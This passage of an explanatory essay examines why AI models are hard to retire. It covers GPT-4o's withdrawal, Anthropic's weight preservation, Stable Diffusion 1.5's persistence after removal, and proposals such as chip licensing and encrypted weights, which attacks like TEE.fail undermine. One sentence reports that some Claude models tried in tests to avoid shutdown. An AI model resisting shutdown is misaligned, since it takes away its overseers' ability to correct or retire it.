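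Some people could continue with GPT-4o through other chat programs that use OpenAI's API, but they soon lost access to the version used in ChatGPT. Its API name, chatgpt-4o-latest, stopped working on 17 February, four days after the retirement. OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to issue a dated snapshot of the newer version, but Wu found that it never did. The newest remaining snapshot was from November 2024, and it will be available only until January 2027.

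Other campaigners have asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's parameters. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked for the March 2025 version, citing OpenAI's low risk ratings for GPT-4o in cybersecurity, biology and autonomy. Those ratings don't cover emotional dependence or delusions, the harms at issue in the lawsuits. The coalition also asked OpenAI to at least promise not to delete the model. According to 量子位, OpenAI had not replied by October.

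### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

Anthropic had already made such a promise on 4 November 2025, when it committed to preserving the parameters of every model it had released publicly, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Haggstrom quotes the commitment in *On model weight preservation*.

Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it about its development and use and records the answers. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the answers were mostly neutral about retirement but included a request for more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then published a page of advice for those users. The Decoder reports that safety was a major motive for the commitments, because some Claude models had tried in tests to avoid being shut down.

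Preserving a model doesn't by itself let anyone use it, but Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available after retiring it on 5 January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, all paying users of the company's chat service can still select the model, and developers can request access. Anthropic has made no similar commitment for later models, because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. In *Model deprecations*, it says it hopes to make past models public again "at some point".

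OpenAI could make the same preservation promise at little cost, and could then restore GPT-4o later for research or for users. Whether to keep offering access is a harder decision. Opus 3 was popular, but GPT-4o was the subject of lawsuits over deaths, so OpenAI would have to weigh more than the cost of running it.

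## Open-weight models, which no update can reach

Anthropic has promised to keep the parameters of its retired models, but it still decides who may use them. When a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone who downloads them can decide who may use their copy. The download is a file of numbers that an ordinary program loads and calculates with. One popular small language model, SmolLM2, takes up 271 megabytes.

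### Why the four methods fail

A Switch will not boot old firmware because Nintendo's bootloader runs first and checks the fuses. An ordinary computer has no such check for AI models. Its graphics processor multiplies the numbers it receives without verifying a signature or enforcing a minimum version.

The program that loads the model could make such a check, but the owner chooses that program too and may never update it. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year to find computers running Ollama, a free program for using downloaded models. For each of five security flaws, they tracked the computers running a version of Ollama that predated the fix. By the end, only 0.43% to 2.90% of these computers, depending on the flaw, were running a repaired version at the same address. Many others no longer appeared in the scans, and some of those may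 have been updated. Even so, a version check added to Ollama would probably have reached few of these computers.

Apple's server has to approve each installation of iOS, but nobody has to approve loading an open-weight model. Some publishers make people accept a licence first, but that check applies only to the download. In the forum thread *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user could not accept the licence for an image model because its publisher had deleted the page. Another user pointed to a page with the same content.

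An open-weight model doesn't need an online service either, so its publisher has nothing to withhold. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on a phone with no signal.

The publisher of an open-weight model can delete its own copy but nobody else's, and a new safeguard classifier wouldn't reach other people's copies. Users can stay on the version they have or go back to any version that somebody has kept.

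### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates images from text. Runway published it in October 2022 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Stability AI had paid for the computing power to train it, and the two companies' rights were unclear from the start. In the discussion *Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face's staff responded to a takedown request by marking the page to say the rights were disputed, but the model stayed up for almost two years.

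In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that the dataset behind Stable Diffusion contained links to child sexual abuse images. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, they also found that an older, lightly filtered version of the model was the most popular one for generating explicit imagery. One of the researchers, David Thiel, called for withdrawing models that could still produce abuse images.

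Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in late August 2024, calling this a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained. In *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (IEEE Spectrum, 2024), safety researchers wrote that they had recently asked why the model was still available and thought their questions had prompted the removal. They also found it still available on Civitai, another site for sharing models, along with hundreds of models derived from it.

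By 7 September a replacement page on Hugging Face offered the same model under a name without Runway's in it.

| Date | Page on Hugging Face | Downloads in a month |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Runway's original | Over 6 million |
| April 2025 | Replacement | 3.77 million |
| November 2025 | Replacement | 2.36 million |

The first figure comes from IEEE Spectrum and the others from Hugging Face. Downloads kept falling while the replacement was freely available, so newer models may explain the decline better than the removal does. The figures are also volatile. Monthly downloads of a companion model for editing parts of a picture dropped from 3.31 million to 476,000 between April and November 2025, perhaps because a few automated systems stopped fetching it.

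### A promise to use the latest version

Clause 7 of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 licence, *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), requires users to make "reasonable efforts to use the latest version of the Model."

Unlike a fuse, which stops even an owner who wants to disobey, this clause affects only people who are willing to comply or who fear a lawsuit. To enforce it, the licensor would have to find someone running the old version on a private computer, then show that this person hadn't made reasonable efforts to change. The licensor also reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely and to update the model electronically, but the model file cannot receive such commands.

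The clause is hard to interpret, too. Runway published version 1.5, while Stability AI published the later versions, and the licence doesn't explain whether one company's users must move to another company's model. It also grants everyone a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence, which fits poorly with a duty to stop using the model. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (Mitchell, 2023) identifies a similar gap in another clause. People who pass the model on must make its use restrictions enforceable, but the licence doesn't specify who may enforce them.

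The RAIL Initiative, which promotes these licences, explains that the drafters intended the duty to update for rare, critical failures, so that users of a dangerous model would have to move to a repaired version. Critics pointed out that the wording could force people to pay for every new version, even a worse one. The next licence in the series, Open RAIL++-M, dropped the duty. SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide* lists Stable Diffusion 2 and XL under that licence.

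Google made the same change to the terms for Gemma, its family of open-weight models. The original terms of February 2024 required users to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. Willison (2024) objected that people run their own models partly to avoid updates that break carefully tested prompts. By April 2026 the *Gemma Terms of Use* no longer included this requirement. Google still reserves the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", and users who break the terms must delete their copies if Google ends the agreement, but these are again promises with no mechanism to enforce them.

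Newer models often come with even fewer conditions. Willison (2026) notes that Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 both use Apache 2.0, a standard software licence. This licence does not require users to update.

### What publishers can still do

A publisher can stop offering the old model and ask other sites to remove it. This makes the model harder to find, which may be enough to deter casual users. When somebody breaks a licence, the RAIL Initiative recommends approaching the hosting site before going to court.

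Removing a model from a hosting site works badly against people determined to keep it. After Civitai announced a ban on models that imitate real people, its users organised to copy more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, studied 23,947 image models advertised for uses that the major sharing sites prohibit or restrict. About 41% had copies on more than one site, and 12% remained accessible after a ban on the site that first hosted them. People had the most reason to save these models, so the figures probably overstate how well an ordinary outdated model would survive.

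Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers could switch to a newer version, and their customers would have to follow, as OpenAI's do. But the model's publisher can only ask these companies to switch. DeepInfra still offered *stable-diffusion-v1-5* on its website in September 2025, a year after Runway withdrew it.

Governments can discourage use in a similar way. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that a US order in October 2026 restricted the Chinese company DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian purchasing. It is unclear how the order applies to models that others have built from DeepSeek's. It does not affect copies that people already have.

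A better successor probably does more than any of these measures, because people switch to it voluntarily. Hugging Face (2026) cites research by Choksi and colleagues showing that engagement with a new open model peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average.

Despite that average, a few models stay in use for years. Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024 and replaced it with Llama 3.1 three months later. In June 2026, Hugging Face still listed 1.03 million monthly downloads for one version of Llama 3 and 8.79 million for a version of Qwen2.5, also from 2024. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) counted more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 during 2025.

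Downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Friedman points out in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* that they count how often files are fetched. An automated system may fetch the same model every day, while a person who downloaded it once and uses it daily doesn't appear in later figures.

Xu and colleagues' scan gives more direct evidence, because it recorded which models were installed. It found Llama 3 on 360 of the 362 days observed, on an average of about 1,400 computers a day. The scan covered only computers that anyone on the internet could reach, so it missed most private use. It also didn't show which of the installed models people were using.

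A publisher has its best chance to fix a flaw for everyone before it releases the parameters. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 17 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. During those ten days, Moonshot could still have replaced the model or put a new filter in front of it.

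### Chips that need renewed permission

Model weights are a file of numbers and can't restrict their own use, so some researchers want to build control into the hardware. Under a proposal called offline licensing, an AI chip would stop or slow down unless its owner regularly obtained a new licence. A regulator or the chip's maker would sign each licence for one chip and a set amount of computing. The chip would verify the signature and track how much of that amount it had used. Like Apple's tickets, each licence would include the chip's number and a nonce.

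In 2024, James Petrie published a version of this design that might need only a firmware update on some existing chips. The chips would need verified firmware, secure storage and anti-rollback, which Petrie thought NVIDIA's H100 already had. People with physical access could still attack the chips, but attacking thousands of them might be expensive.

In 2026 offline licensing was still a proposal, and no AI chip on general sale appears to require it. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, focused on verifying where exported chips are, which is a much smaller step.

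Offline licensing would also be a poor way to retire one model, because a licence permits computing in general. To block Stable Diffusion 1.5, the chip would have to recognise it. It could compare the file's fingerprint with a list, but users can change the fingerprint by training the model slightly further or rounding its numbers to save space. Small models also run on home computers bought years ago. Offline licensing would have most effect on models that need many data-centre chips. One is probably Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily Online, 2026) describes as the largest open model in the world.

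Licensing records would reveal how much computing each chip owner used, and a chip that checked for forbidden models would have to inspect its owner's work. Whoever issued the licences could also shut down a rival company or another country's hospitals. In August 2025 NVIDIA rejected kill switches in its chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in selling unrestricted chips, but the risk is real, since anyone who stole the signing key or blocked renewals would gain power over every chip that relied on those licences.

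### Encrypted parameters

Another proposal would let people download a model without being able to read its parameters:

1. The publisher encrypts the parameters and keeps the key.
2. The user's computer sends an attestation, like the one a phone sends to a bank, showing that it has protected hardware and approved software.
3. The publisher's server checks the attestation and sends the key in a form that only the protected hardware can open.
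4. The hardware decrypts the parameters in protected memory and runs the model.

To retire the model, the publisher would stop sending keys. This would affect existing users only if their hardware had to discard the key regularly and request a new one. Otherwise, they could keep running the model, just as iPhones can keep running a version of iOS that Apple no longer signs.

Much of the technology already exists. NVIDIA's data-centre chips have supported protected memory and attestation since the H100, and in 2025 Google announced that customers could run its closed Gemini models on their own premises with this kind of protection. No leading open-weight model appears to use the method. One that did would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, because only the publisher could inspect or freely change its parameters.

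The publisher's server would learn which computers ran the model and when. But the protected memory can improve privacy by hiding a user's requests from the company that owns the computer. Protecting the publisher from the user is harder, since the user can open the machine. In October 2025 researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. They could also use the attack to undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's chips.

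A single successful attack would matter more for a model than for a console. Modifying an Xbox 360 unlocks only that machine, and the next owner has to repeat the work, whereas someone who extracts a model's parameters can post them online for anyone to run on ordinary hardware. Neither proposal would affect the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that people already have.

### The case for having no control

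Researchers need old models to repeat old experiments. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology. Of these, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. For 7,067 of those papers, providers had shut down at least one of the closed models by June 2026. For 1,348, they had shut down all of them, so nobody could rerun the closed-model part of the work through an official service.

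These counts are approximate because only 14% of mentions of closed models gave an exact snapshot, and the researchers had to infer the status of many others from names such as "GPT-4". Publishing the parameters solves only part of the problem, since papers left out the model's size in 19% of mentions of open-weight models and developers often keep the training data secret. But a researcher who has saved the file and recorded the settings can rerun the experiment without a company's permission.

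Dong and colleagues also value independence from providers and governments, since nobody can remotely withdraw or alter a local copy. Customers of hosted models recently had reason to worry about access. US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, and Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because it ran out of computing capacity. Publishing K3's parameters would let other companies run it.

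A local copy also protects people from losing a tool that works, the way ChatGPT users lost GPT-4o. Users of an open-weight model can test its successor and keep the old version if they prefer it. But they have to maintain it themselves, and 24% of the 1,411 developers in Mozilla's survey named maintenance and updates as a challenge of using open models.
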